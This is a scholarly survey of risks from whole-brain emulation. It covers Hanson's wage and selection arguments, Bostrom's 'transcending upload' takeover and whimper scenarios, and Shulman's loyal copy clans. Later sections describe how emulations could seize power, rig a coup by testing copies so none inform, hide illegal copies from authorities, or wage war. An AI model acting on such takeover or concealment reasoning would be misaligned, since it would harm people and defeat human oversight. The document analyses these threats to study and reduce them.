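# Risks from whole-brain emulation: extinction, domination and estimates of their probability

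## What whole-brain emulation is and which outcomes count as catastrophes

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology that would copy a particular person's brain into software. If it worked, the software would think, remember and act much as that person did, and anyone with the file and a large enough computer could run it. Each running copy is called an emulation. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written on the subject since 1994, calls it an "em", and older texts call it an "upload". Most of the literature on the technology's dangers concerns what would happen to biological humans once such copies were cheap, and a smaller part concerns the emulations themselves.

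### From a brain to a program

The term "emulation" comes from computer science, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also matches the internal causes of those results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. An emulation would therefore carry over a person's skills, loyalties and grudges, including those nobody wrote down.

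Making an emulation requires three things, the first of which is a scan. Technicians would chemically preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and image every slice. Participants in the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap broadly agreed that this would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Present methods destroy the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest piece of human brain yet mapped in such detail at 0.00007 per cent of the whole.

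The next step is to model the cells. Software has to trace each neuron through the slices, find its connections, identify its type and estimate the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each type of cell also needs a mathematical model that calculates how incoming signals change the cell's state and what signals it sends out. A wiring diagram does not provide all of this information, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues count recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability.

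Finally, somebody has to run the model on hardware with enough memory and processing power, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body in an environment it can perceive.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete list of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts affect one another, would be enough to emulate it without a theory of how it produces intelligence. They also assume that details below some scale don't matter, so that a simplified model of a synapse, for example, can replace a model of its chemistry. If no such scale exists, whole-brain emulation is infeasible and the risks in this literature do not arise.

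Their roadmap also distinguishes several meanings of "success". An emulation might fill a person's social role, doing their job and convincing their colleagues. It might also have conscious experience, or be the same person as the original in the sense that matters to someone deciding whether to be scanned. Arguments about wages, war and political control require only that emulations can fill the role. Shulman (2010) states in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that software sufficiently similar to people could replace them in almost any cognitive task, whether or not it has mental states. The charge that emulations would be slaves depends much more on whether they are conscious.

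### Where the risks come from

An emulation is a file, so it can be copied along with its skills, whereas people take decades to raise and each have to learn a trade. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives the example of training one emulation to be a good lawyer and then making a billion copies of it.

An emulation can also run at different speeds. Its speed-up is how many times faster it runs than a biological brain. According to Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, the hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to the speed-up over a wide range.

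Suppose that a firm makes 1,000 copies of one engineer and runs each at 1,000 times ordinary speed. In one calendar year, the copies together experience a million years. Under Hanson's cost rule, the firm could get the same amount of work for the same money by running a million copies at ordinary speed. But the fast copies would finish sooner if each step of the work depended on the one before. They could complete a plan that takes one mind ten years to think through in under four days, which a million slow copies could not match. If a biological human took one minute to answer a question, a fast copy would experience a wait of nearly seventeen hours.

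Emulations could also be saved and restored. Shulman imagines an employer who stores a worker at her freshest, starts a new copy from that state for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations. An organisation could use the same procedure to maintain loyalty, by testing one saved version exhaustively, copying it as often as it liked, and replacing each copy before experience could change its mind. This could produce an army or police force whose members, unlike ordinary soldiers and police officers, would have little time to develop doubts about their orders.

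How much people could edit an emulation is less certain. Shulman suggests changing the software to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences. He concedes that most changes would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but an experimenter could delete the failures and copy the rare success. Hanson assumes that the brain will be poorly understood and that only a limited set of tweaks will be possible. His assumption fits the roadmap better, because people could build an emulation without a theory of the mind, and building it would not give them one. Trial and error on millions of copies might still produce improvements that no theory had predicted.

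Lastly, emulations would not age as bodies do. In *Whole brain emulation*, a 2022 profile, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours argues that if rulers neither die nor physically decay, their values could stay in force for a very long time, in the worst cases as a stable totalitarianism. Hanson expects a limit, because minds would grow fragile and worse at adapting after perhaps several centuries of experience. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience three centuries in under four months. A ruler could avoid this decline by restarting from an earlier saved state, but would lose whatever he had learned since.

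### Five outcomes

Discussions of catastrophe from emulation often run together outcomes that have different victims.

In total extinction everyone dies, including emulations. Emulations need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, so a war that destroyed the industry that supplies these could kill them too. In replacement, biological humans die out and emulations live on. The usual definition of existential risk, which Shulman takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. Total extinction fits the annihilation clause, but replacement does not, because emulations of humans are themselves intelligent life from Earth. Philosophers disagree over whether replacement would be a loss at all.

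Displacement leaves biological humans alive but without jobs, income or control over events. They could still live comfortably. Hanson told io9 that most humans would need assets other than their ability to work, such as shares, property or patents, and that those without any might or might not receive charity. The outcome then depends on whether the owners keep their assets. Expropriation, the taking of those assets by force or by law, would leave people who had lived off them destitute, and they may not survive for long.

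Emulations could be enslaved, owned as a firm owns software. Biological humans might prosper in such a world, as the owners. Economics does not settle whether this would happen because, as Hanson points out, supply and demand set the price of labour but do not determine who owns the labourer. He adds that slavery has historically offered little profit where wages were near subsistence, and he expects emulation wages to fall to about that level. That is a reason to expect less slavery, but it does not apply to owners who want obedience more than profit.

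The remaining outcome is rule over everybody by one state or by one copy clan, meaning all the emulations copied from a single person. Either would be a singleton, the term Bostrom uses in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) for a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. Shulman describes how a government could copy a few reliable saved emulations billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, until there is one watcher for every other resident. A singleton is a catastrophe if its rulers have bad aims and nobody can remove them, but it need not be one. Bostrom argues that humanity would need a singleton to take control of its own evolution, and Shulman notes that the same watchers could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

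Several of these outcomes can occur at once. If one clan of emulations owns all the others and pays biological humans a pension, then humans have been displaced, emulations are enslaved, and one party rules. Adding up separate probabilities for each outcome would count that scenario three times.

### Three kinds of probability

Probability estimates in this debate cover different events. Some give the chance that emulations will arrive by a certain date, and these tend to be conditional. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance of arrival before 2064 if whole-brain emulation is feasible, and 80,000 Hours thought arrival likely this century unless other forms of AI came first.

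Another question is how likely a catastrophe would be once emulations exist. This is a conditional probability, and to get an overall probability one has to multiply it by the chance of arrival. Take a 5 per cent chance that emulations arrive this century and a 60 per cent chance that catastrophe follows if they do (both figures are illustrative):

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3 per cent.

A writer who thinks that emulations would probably cause a catastrophe if they were built can agree with one who puts the total risk at 3 per cent, because the total also depends on how likely emulations are to be built.

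The third kind is a hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. A hazard of 1 per cent a year adds up to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent, over fifty years. For emulations, the hazard per year also depends on whether the years are calendar years or years of the emulations' experience. If the danger depends on how much happens among emulations that run at a speed-up of 1,000, a hazard of 0.001 per cent per year of their experience is about 1 per cent per calendar year. A society could therefore look very stable to its fast members and still be likely to collapse within the lifetime of a biological human who depends on it.

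### Domination

Death tolls and income figures don't measure the harm of living well only as long as someone else allows it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to define this harm precisely. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he writes that a person suffers domination in a choice insofar as another agent has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will, even if the agent never uses that power. Interference means removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

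His usual example, which he credited to the Romans in an interview with the magazine Persuasion, is the slave of a kindly master. The slave does much as he pleases, but only because the master allows it. A slave who learned to keep the master in a good mood would face less interference but be no freer. Improving the master's character would not help either. The remedy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains, is to reduce the master's power over the slave, by law or by making the slave less dependent on him.

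Whoever controls the computer running an emulation has this power to an extreme degree, since they can pause, delete, copy or perhaps edit the emulation. An emulation can be dominated even if it is treated well. On Pettit's account, people can also be dominated without knowing it, though the dominating party must be aware of its own power. Biological humans who lived on the goodwill of emulations would also be in the slave's position, however generous the emulations were. Competition that merely drove down humans' wages would not dominate them, since domination requires an individual or collective agent that could interfere. Pettit treats domination as an evil suffered by natural persons, so anyone who extends the idea to emulations must first argue that they count.

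Some philosophers object that non-domination is only an obscure name for security against interference. Pettit replies that a benevolent master may make interference just as improbable as a good law does, but is still a master. The dispute affects estimates of risk. If the objection is right, the loss to biological humans under well-disposed emulations is as small as the chance that those emulations turn on them. If Pettit is right, much of the loss is certain once the emulations have the power to interfere, and a low probability of expropriation does not reduce it.

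Others doubt that such dependence is always bad, citing children's dependence on their parents. Pettit objects most firmly to power over the basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house or making contracts, and these include most of what biological humans could lose to emulations. Many critics of emulation speak only of slavery, or of humans at the mercy of machines, without making clear whether they are predicting cruelty or objecting to the power itself.

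## The first arguments: falling wages, selection and takeover, 1988 to 2004

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to replace humanity and was cheerful about the prospect. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he described a world in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which carry on its culture without its genes. To predict when this would happen, he estimated in *After Life* (1989) that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, and 10,000 times as many to do the work of the whole brain. Based on the fall in the price of computing since 1900, he thought supercomputers would reach the whole-brain level in a little over twenty years and personal computers in about forty.

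Moravec expected most of these machines to be robots, which engineers would improve step by step, roughly as evolution had improved animals. People who wanted to take part could move their minds into machines. For everyone else, Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, foresaw a long and comfortable retirement. Robots would do the work, voters would tax the automated companies, and the government would pay out the proceeds as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". The companies' software would make them want to obey. Anyone who became a machine would have to give up their vote, their pension and their right to live on Earth, in return for a severance payment and complete freedom in space. Competition there would be harsh, and beings that fell behind would probably become raw material for their neighbours.

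This retirement depends on machines that like to serve. Moravec thought engineers could build such machines, whereas enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, because humans inherit needs and motives of their own. An emulation would have the needs, motives and ambitions of the person it was copied from, so anyone who wanted work from it would have to pay or coerce it.

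### How copying drives down wages

Robin Hanson had begun with wages two months earlier. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that intelligence is so hard to design that engineers will learn to copy brains before they can write software that does what brains do. He compared copying a brain to moving a program to a new type of computer. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and acknowledged that many of his colleagues disagreed with him about how hard intelligence is to design. If he was right, human labour would still be valuable when the first emulations appeared, and investors would have good reason to pay for more emulations.

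His example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and she would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy would start with none of these. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on what it could earn. The copy could borrow the price of its computer and body and repay the loan from its wages. She will keep accepting such offers until the wage falls to the lowest income at which she thinks life is worth living.

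The supply of biological lawyers is inelastic, meaning that it grows only slowly when pay rises. The supply of emulated lawyers would be extremely elastic, because somebody could profit by making another copy whenever a copy could earn more than it cost to run.

Suppose that 100,000 biological humans work as contract lawyers and earn $100,000 a year each, while an emulated lawyer costs $2,000 a year to run, including payments on its hardware. Suppose also that clients always spend $10 billion a year on contracts, so that the wage is $10 billion divided by the number of lawyers. (These figures are illustrative.) As copies enter the trade, the wage changes as follows:

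| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Wage minus the cost of running a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $98,000 |
| 200,000 | $50,000 | $48,000 |
| 500,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 5,000,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

Copying stops at 5 million lawyers, when the wage has fallen to $2,000 a year and another copy would earn only enough to cover its own costs. If biological humans can't live on less than $20,000 a year, the last of them leaves the profession soon after the total passes 500,000. At the end there are fifty times as many lawyers as at the start, and all of them are emulations. If the price of hardware then halves, the wage falls to $1,000 and the number of lawyers can rise to 10 million.

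The result depends on competition. If one woman's copies were the only emulated lawyers and could agree on how many of them there should be, they would do far better to stop copying early and keep the wage high. Hanson expected some copy clans to limit their numbers this way. But a few rival clans would be enough to bring the wage down, as long as there were too many to collude. The rivals needn't have started out as lawyers, because a copy of any capable person could borrow money, study law and enter the trade if the wage covered the cost of training.

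Hanson also mentioned several things that would slow the fall in wages. Early emulations would have poor bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. A trade that depends on new ideas might gain little from a million workers who all think alike. Emulations new to a job would also learn most of it from their coworkers, who at first would be biological humans working at ordinary speed. But bodies would improve, and emulations would come to work mainly with one another. The need for variety would protect human wages only until enough different people had become emulations.

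### Selection among copies

Hanson accepted that few capable people today would agree to work for bare subsistence, but he thought this would make little difference in the end. Suppose a thousand contract lawyers become emulations. Of these, 999 refuse to be copied once the wage falls below $10,000 a year, and one is content with $2,500. The 999 stop allowing copies when there are a million lawyers. The other keeps allowing them until there are 4 million, by which time at least three-quarters of the world's contract lawyers are copies of her.

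In this example, an unusual attitude becomes common because the market favors copies of people who hold it, not because anyone changes her mind. The wage that matters here is pay per unit of work, as Hanson noted, so someone who wanted a good hourly rate could still come to predominate if she worked fast enough.

Once the most willing people had filled the trade, their values could shift further only as they aged or got used to hardship. Hanson thought lenders would speed this up by seeking capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. He also raised the possibility of trial and error on saved copies, using the equivalent of drugs or even torture. He did not advocate this and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he expected somebody to do it if it worked.

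In the long run, he argued, selection would favour lineages that earned the highest return on their investments, including investments in new copies. People who copied themselves simply because they enjoyed it would become numerous and then go broke, while people reluctant to copy themselves would own a shrinking share of the world. The winners would rest only when it made them more productive and would give up all other luxuries. If most new copies failed but a few earned a great deal, selection would also favour people who regarded the deletion of a failed copy as a small loss of memory. The desire for children might be the hardest to lose, although a child would be a bad investment compared with a trained adult who could be copied at once.

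Hanson did not think that the emulations would be worse off because of this, since they would have chosen to be many poorer copies rather than one richer person, much as parents choose the expense of a family. But this comparison makes the process look better than it is, because selection determines who exists to be satisfied. People who would have hated such a life would be rare in the population, and their rarity doesn't show that the life is good. The original woman also agrees to terms that her copies have to live with, possibly after their own views have drifted.

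### Who gains from the fall in wages

According to Hanson, total wealth would rise even as wages fell. The legal example shows how. Clients who used to pay $100,000 for a year of a lawyer's time now pay $2,000, and they buy fifty times as much of it. Adding up what each extra year of work is worth to them above its price gives their gain:

$10 billion × ln(100,000 / 2,000) ≈ $39 billion a year.

The biological lawyers lose $10 billion a year. Clients could compensate them in full and still be $29 billion better off. But this calculation assumes clients have as much to spend as before. If copies enter every trade at once, most clients lose their wages too, and the gains go to whoever owns the computers, the land and the loans that the emulations are paying off.

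Hanson therefore advised biological humans to own some of those things. He argued that most of them could stop working and grow steadily richer if they held a range of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, and if a large enough part of the emulations' wages went to repaying those loans. He suggested that people trade part of their future wages for mutual fund shares while those wages were still worth something or, if they couldn't, save more.

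This doesn't help people who have nothing to save and whose future wages no one wants to buy. Hanson preferred taxing emulations and copying, and giving the proceeds to those who lose out, to banning the technology. He admitted that the losers would be hard to identify and that political systems often fail to find such bargains, so people without property might well get no compensation.

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the scenario in a 2004 book as a "dismal, elitist utopia", and he and Hanson argued about it by email in 2006. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) records the exchange. Hughes read the original paper as a recommendation, but Hanson replied that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest, and add policies afterwards. Hughes wanted transfers from rich to poor, such as a guaranteed basic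 income, and said the billions of people living on a few dollars a day had little reason to expect a share of the boom.

Hanson then asked who the poor would be. An emulation earning $2,500 a year has a far lower income than a retired biological human with a house and a pension. But a clan of 4 million such emulations earns $10 billion a year, which makes it very rich if it counts as a single party. If one measures income against the cost of staying alive, the pensioner may be the poor one, since a body costs much more to maintain than a program. Hughes found the problem troubling and had no settled answer, but he wondered about a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

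Hanson notes in a footnote to his 1994 paper that his tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. This matters for the safety of biological humans because the emulations paying for the pensions would almost certainly notice.

### Would emulations revolt?

Hanson considered whether emulations might refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's property. He compared this to short people rising up one night to kill the tall. He wrote that many groups could take over a society by force if they could coordinate, but they rarely try because the rebels would fear becoming the next targets and because they have friends outside their group, as short people have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their owners. He therefore advised letting emulations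 live among biological humans, and trade and borrow through the same institutions. He warned that banishing them to space or the oceans, owning them as property or taxing them especially heavily would risk conflict.

That last warning is hard to reconcile with his remedy for poverty. The tax that supports people without property falls on emulations in particular, and it must rise with the number of biological humans it supports. If it provokes a revolt, people who had diversified their assets could lose them too.

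The comparison with short people has other weaknesses. Unlike short people, emulations could double their numbers in an afternoon, and they could be divided into clans of copies whose members may trust one another much more than strangers do. It would also be hard for a human to stay friends with an emulation running 1,000 times faster. Hanson's claim that segregation would make matters worse is more convincing, but it doesn't follow that integration would be enough.

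He saw no distinct military danger in the technology itself. Soldiers with backups would make military labour cheap, as emulation would in other trades, but would not settle whether attack was easier than defence. He worried more about a sudden transition. If politicians delayed emulation, computers would keep getting cheaper, so the first emulations could multiply faster and the first few people copied would have a bigger advantage over everyone else. He concluded that it would be better to speed up the research. This assumes that nobody would use the delay to prepare. A government that used the time to spread share ownership or set up the pensions might face a faster transition with fewer people at risk.

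### Takeover by a single emulation

Hughes told Hanson that he regarded the scenario as an existential risk, similar to runaway AI but with "individual viral egos" in place of one machine. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already sorted such risks into four classes and included emulation in two of them, "shrieks" and "whimpers". In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much past its present condition. In a "shriek", humanity does develop, but into a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly evolves away from nearly everything people value.

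The shriek is a takeover by what Bostrom calls a "transcending upload". He supposes that emulations come before human-level AI. An emulation is easier to improve than a brain because someone can run it faster, give it more computing resources or streamline its design. It might eventually become good enough at this to improve itself, and each improved version would be better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one emulation could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed near the human level. It could invent new technologies, prevent other people from becoming emulations, and arrange the world to suit itself. In the worst case, he writes, the result would be "worse than worthless".

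The takeover Bostrom describes depends on how quickly an emulation can repeatedly redesign itself. Suppose that each redesign doubles the emulation's speed and takes it one year of subjective time. The first redesign takes one calendar year, the second six months and the third three months, so any number of redesigns can be finished within two years. Two years after the first emulation starts, a rival that started six months later has completed only two redesigns and runs at four times its original speed. Now suppose that each redesign needs twice as much thought as the one before. Every redesign then takes a calendar year, and the rival is never more than one doubling behind. The takeover requires something like the first case, and Bostrom says only that one could imagine it.

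Hanson's assumptions point towards the second case. Building an emulation would not supply a theory of the mind, so an emulated neuroscientist would start out knowing no more about the mind than her colleagues. She could do more research per calendar year, but the factories that make better computers would still run at physical speeds. There would probably be more than one copy of her, since any firm able to run one emulation could run several.

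Bostrom nevertheless took the scenario seriously. He ordered the items in each class roughly by how probable he thought they were, and he listed the transcending upload first among the shrieks, ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence and a repressive world government.

### The slow loss of what people value

In his whimper scenario, Bostrom extends Hanson's point about selection. Given the resources, emulations and other machine minds could reproduce almost instantly, and they could redesign themselves in advance for the competition they foresaw, so they would evolve very quickly. The activities that best helped them compete might not be ones that people value. Play, for instance, presumably evolved because it was useful to our ancestors. If it stops being useful, those who still spend time on it, whom Bostrom calls "hobbyists", will be at a disadvantage.

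He distinguishes relative loss from absolute loss. Suppose two groups of emulations start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on music and holidays and grows by 9 per cent. The second group owns about 29 per cent of the total after a century and about 1 per cent after five centuries. This loss is only relative, because the group's own wealth multiplies more than 5,000 times in the first century alone. But if property isn't secure, the larger group can take what the smaller one has, and the smaller group dies out.

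Biological humans would be extreme hobbyists, since nearly all their consumption would be unproductive by the standards of an emulation economy. Hanson told those who didn't want to be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Such marginalization is the first way of losing, and whether they would also lose in the second way depends on whether their property rights survive.

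In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom described two ways competition could eliminate the minds themselves. In the first, people hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised programs that do it better, until only a module for making executive decisions is left of each person. In the second, minds stay whole, but those that give up everything except work outcompete the rest. Either could lead to a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody enjoys anything, or nobody is even conscious.

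Bostrom's worry goes beyond Hanson's scenario, in which emulations remain recognisably human. An emulation copies a whole brain, including whatever produces enjoyment and consciousness, so it would have both if a program can have them at all. To remove them, someone would have to know which parts of the brain the work doesn't need. Hanson wrote that the era of uploads would end when people learned to modify minds substantially or to split off parts of them, and he declined to forecast any further. Bostrom's worry begins at about that point. It is harder to test than the wage argument, because no one knows whether consciousness requires extra computation. If every sufficiently capable mind is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness, though it might still remove pleasure.

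### A singleton as the remedy

A society that wanted to protect its hobbyists could tax everyone else on their behalf, but the tax would slow its growth, and it would fall behind any society without one. Bostrom concluded that the only way to avoid the whimper might be a singleton, since only a world without independent competitors could permanently favour an unproductive way of life. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a friendly superintelligence or, in the 2004 paper, a self-sustaining moral code that everyone follows. It could contain many different groups and individuals, as long as none could opt out of the rules.

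In the debate with Hughes, Hanson gave an example of why people would evade partial measures. An emulation's hardware costs $1 a year, and the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. An emulation named John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, they cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, they cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies won't report him. To stop him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation, and they would have to prevent every country from offering a free-wage zone. Hanson doubted that any law could hold wages above about ten times their unregulated level. Hughes, who wanted such laws, agreed that they would require global governance.

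A power able to do all this is itself dangerous, and Bostrom's own list of risks includes two examples. One of his crunches is a world government, perhaps under a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement, that uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from insurrection and then permanently halts progress. One of his shrieks is an intolerant global regime that allows only a small part of the good things an advanced civilisation could have. An authority that can search every computer on Earth already has much of what such a regime would need. Bostrom's remedy therefore works only if the right singleton forms. Even then, people under it could be dominated in Pettit's sense, unless they kept some means of removing its officials.

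Hughes approved of Bostrom's search for a remedy but doubted that the public would want this one. He wrote that most people would rather not live under a tyrant or a superintelligent machine, and would not trust a universal moral code to deter those who broke it. Hughes preferred democratic global government with cheap automated surveillance, though he conceded that democracies had recently spent vast sums unwisely on security and weakened their own liberties in the process.

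Hanson pointed out that the only way to raise emulations' wages far above the cost of hardware is to prevent the vast majority of them from being made. He thought it good to create lives worth living, so he counted this as a serious loss, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights and that limits on copying made perfect sense.

Bostrom also warned that the evolutionary process might be impossible to halt once it had begun. A singleton would therefore have to form early, while the harm was still only a forecast, and nations would have to give up their independence based on an argument that Bostrom himself called a "suggestive narrative".

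The argument for a singleton is also much weaker for those who mainly want biological humans to survive than for those who care about what fills the universe in the very long run. Bostrom admits that if property rights were almost perfectly enforced, hobbyists would lose only their share of the total, which might or might not count as a catastrophe. He doubts such enforcement mainly because it would have to work over cosmic distances. On Earth, several states that respected one another's property laws might keep biological humans alive and rich without a singleton, though they could not preserve the human share of the future.

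### Bostrom's figure of 25 per cent

Bostrom's 2002 paper discusses the chance that an existential disaster "will do us in". His subjective opinion is that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and he adds that the best estimate may be considerably higher. Readers might mistake this figure for an estimate of the risks from emulation, but it covers existential disasters of all kinds.

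The figure is a lower bound for all the existential disasters on his list, including nuclear war, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology, badly programmed superintelligence, asteroids, the end of a computer simulation we might be living in, and dangers that nobody has thought of. He sets no date by which the disaster must happen and doesn't divide the total among its causes. The order of his lists shows which shrieks he thought more likely, but not how likely each one is. The takeover by an emulation is also conditional on emulations arriving before human-level AI. If the total risk were 25 per cent, emulation could account for 1 percentage point of it or 12.5, and the paper gives no reason to prefer either figure.

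## How emulations could seize power: copy clans, war and stolen computers, 2010 to 2014

Bostrom's "transcending upload" would take over by making itself far more intelligent than everyone else, but Carl Shulman described how emulations could take power without becoming more intelligent. He presented the idea in January 2010 at an Oxford seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and published it the same year in his paper on superorganisms. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims, much as worker bees die defending their hive.

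A copy clan would not automatically be a superorganism. As one reader commented on Hanson's reply to Shulman, if every copy believes that the individual comes first, their agreement gives them no advantage as a group. Two copies of a selfish man would have opposed interests despite their identical characters, because each would want to be the one who survives. The argument therefore works only if some people's copies would not put their own survival first, and Shulman tries to show that such people exist.

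### Why a copy might accept deletion

Some people would accept deletion because of what they believe about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters is the continuation of one's memories, intentions and character, rather than strict identity. Someone who agreed with him might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's saved copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He acknowledges that the survey asked about a successor, whereas a deleted worker may leave behind only a sibling copied from the same original.

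Other emulations might accept deletion for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

The number of such people hardly matters, because one could supply any number of copies. Training could also strengthen her loyalty to her copies. Suppose A cares only about her future selves and is about to split into B and C. She cares equally about both, so she will want them to care equally about each other, and she has a reason to undergo training before the split that makes them do so.

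### What a loyal clan could do

Loyal clans would have an advantage in the labour market. At subsistence wages, even a small advantage determines who can afford a computer. If a clan whose members accept deletion gets 10 per cent more work out of each machine, it can pay more rent than emulations that insist on staying alive, and those emulations lose their machines. Shulman expects experiments to widen the gap. A clan could teach the same skill to thousands or millions of its members by different methods, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Some of the methods would work only on copies of the same person, so rival clans could not copy them.

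He also argues that a firm that spends a fortune on improving an emulated worker must stop others from making pirated copies of her, or the extra copies will drive her wage down to the cost of hardware. Courts could help, but people would be strongly tempted to steal her file. A clan with stable common aims could instead limit its own numbers and spend the profits on further improvements.

Copying would also make it easier to turn money into power, as the computer scientist Peter Eckersley discussed in an interview with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published as notes titled *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*. A billionaire who leads poorly will probably fail to build a successful organisation, while a person of modest means who manages people well can sometimes become powerful. But an emulation with money could staff an organisation with copies of itself. Eckersley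 thought that 1,000 times the resources could give it 1,000 times the capacity, with much less need for management.

Conspiracies would become easier for the same reason. Suppose that a coup needs 100 participants and that each independently has a 2 per cent chance of informing the authorities. The chance that none of them informs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the participants are fresh copies of one person with the same knowledge, they will mostly make the same decision, and the chance that none informs is closer to 98 per cent. The plotter could raise it further by trying the proposal on test copies and deleting them afterwards. A government that staffed its whole army from one clan would be especially vulnerable, because anyone who won over one soldier could probably win over all of them. Drawing the army from several clans would reduce this danger but give up some of the uniformity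 that made copied soldiers attractive.

### War between superorganisms

Shulman expects competition between countries to weaken any rules against such clans. He thinks an emulation economy might double every few weeks, so small differences in growth would soon become large differences in power. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the first country's economy doubles every four weeks while the second's doubles every five because it bans self-sacrificing clans. The first economy would be about six times as large after a year and 37 times as large after two. The second country might repeal its ban before then, but if it didn't, the first might become strong enough to disarm it.

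Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. For people who care about their own survival, a first strike means a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, he argues, the loss would be no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day, because it could build new hardware from the spoils and refill it with copies. Recovering from 10 per cent of its old numbers would take a little over three doublings, or about seven weeks at two weeks per doubling.

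Biological humans in either country could not be restored this way. This is one of the clearer routes from emulation to human extinction, and it doesn't require anyone to hate humans or want their property.

The example assumes, however, that the surviving tenth includes enough power stations and chip factories to rebuild the rest. Hanson later forecast that emulations might crowd into a few giant cities. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that this would make them extremely vulnerable, since a few large bombs could kill the whole population. A clan could keep backup files in a remote vault, but the files could not rebuild a chip factory, so an enemy could still deter a superorganism by threatening its industry. Deterrence would fail more easily if each side could attack without destroying what it wanted to capture, as attacks on computers allow.

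### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in an undated blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that people with shared values coordinate somewhat better, but thought the gain would often be small and sharing values would be costly.

Hanson first argued from history that evolution and human institutions have both produced strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one animal's brain work together more closely toward common ends than the members of its species do, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. If copying made loyalty easier to produce, he would expect united groups to become somewhat larger, but he saw no reason why they should grow to include the whole world.

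Shulman's plan of restarting every worker from one saved version also has a drawback. Copies that spend years on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The clan would then have to choose between many specialists, whose values would drift apart, and a single all-rounder, who might be much worse at each job. A mind's values may also not be separate enough from the rest of it to be held fixed while everything else changes. Hanson also doubted that selection could make emulations more loyal without weakening other traits. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so further selection for loyalty would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

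He thought property, contracts and trade could produce most of the economic gains. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and die when it could no longer pay to live. Farmers have long faced similar terms, starving if their land did not feed them. Emulations would need property rights in any case to stop members of other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights within a clan would take little extra effort.

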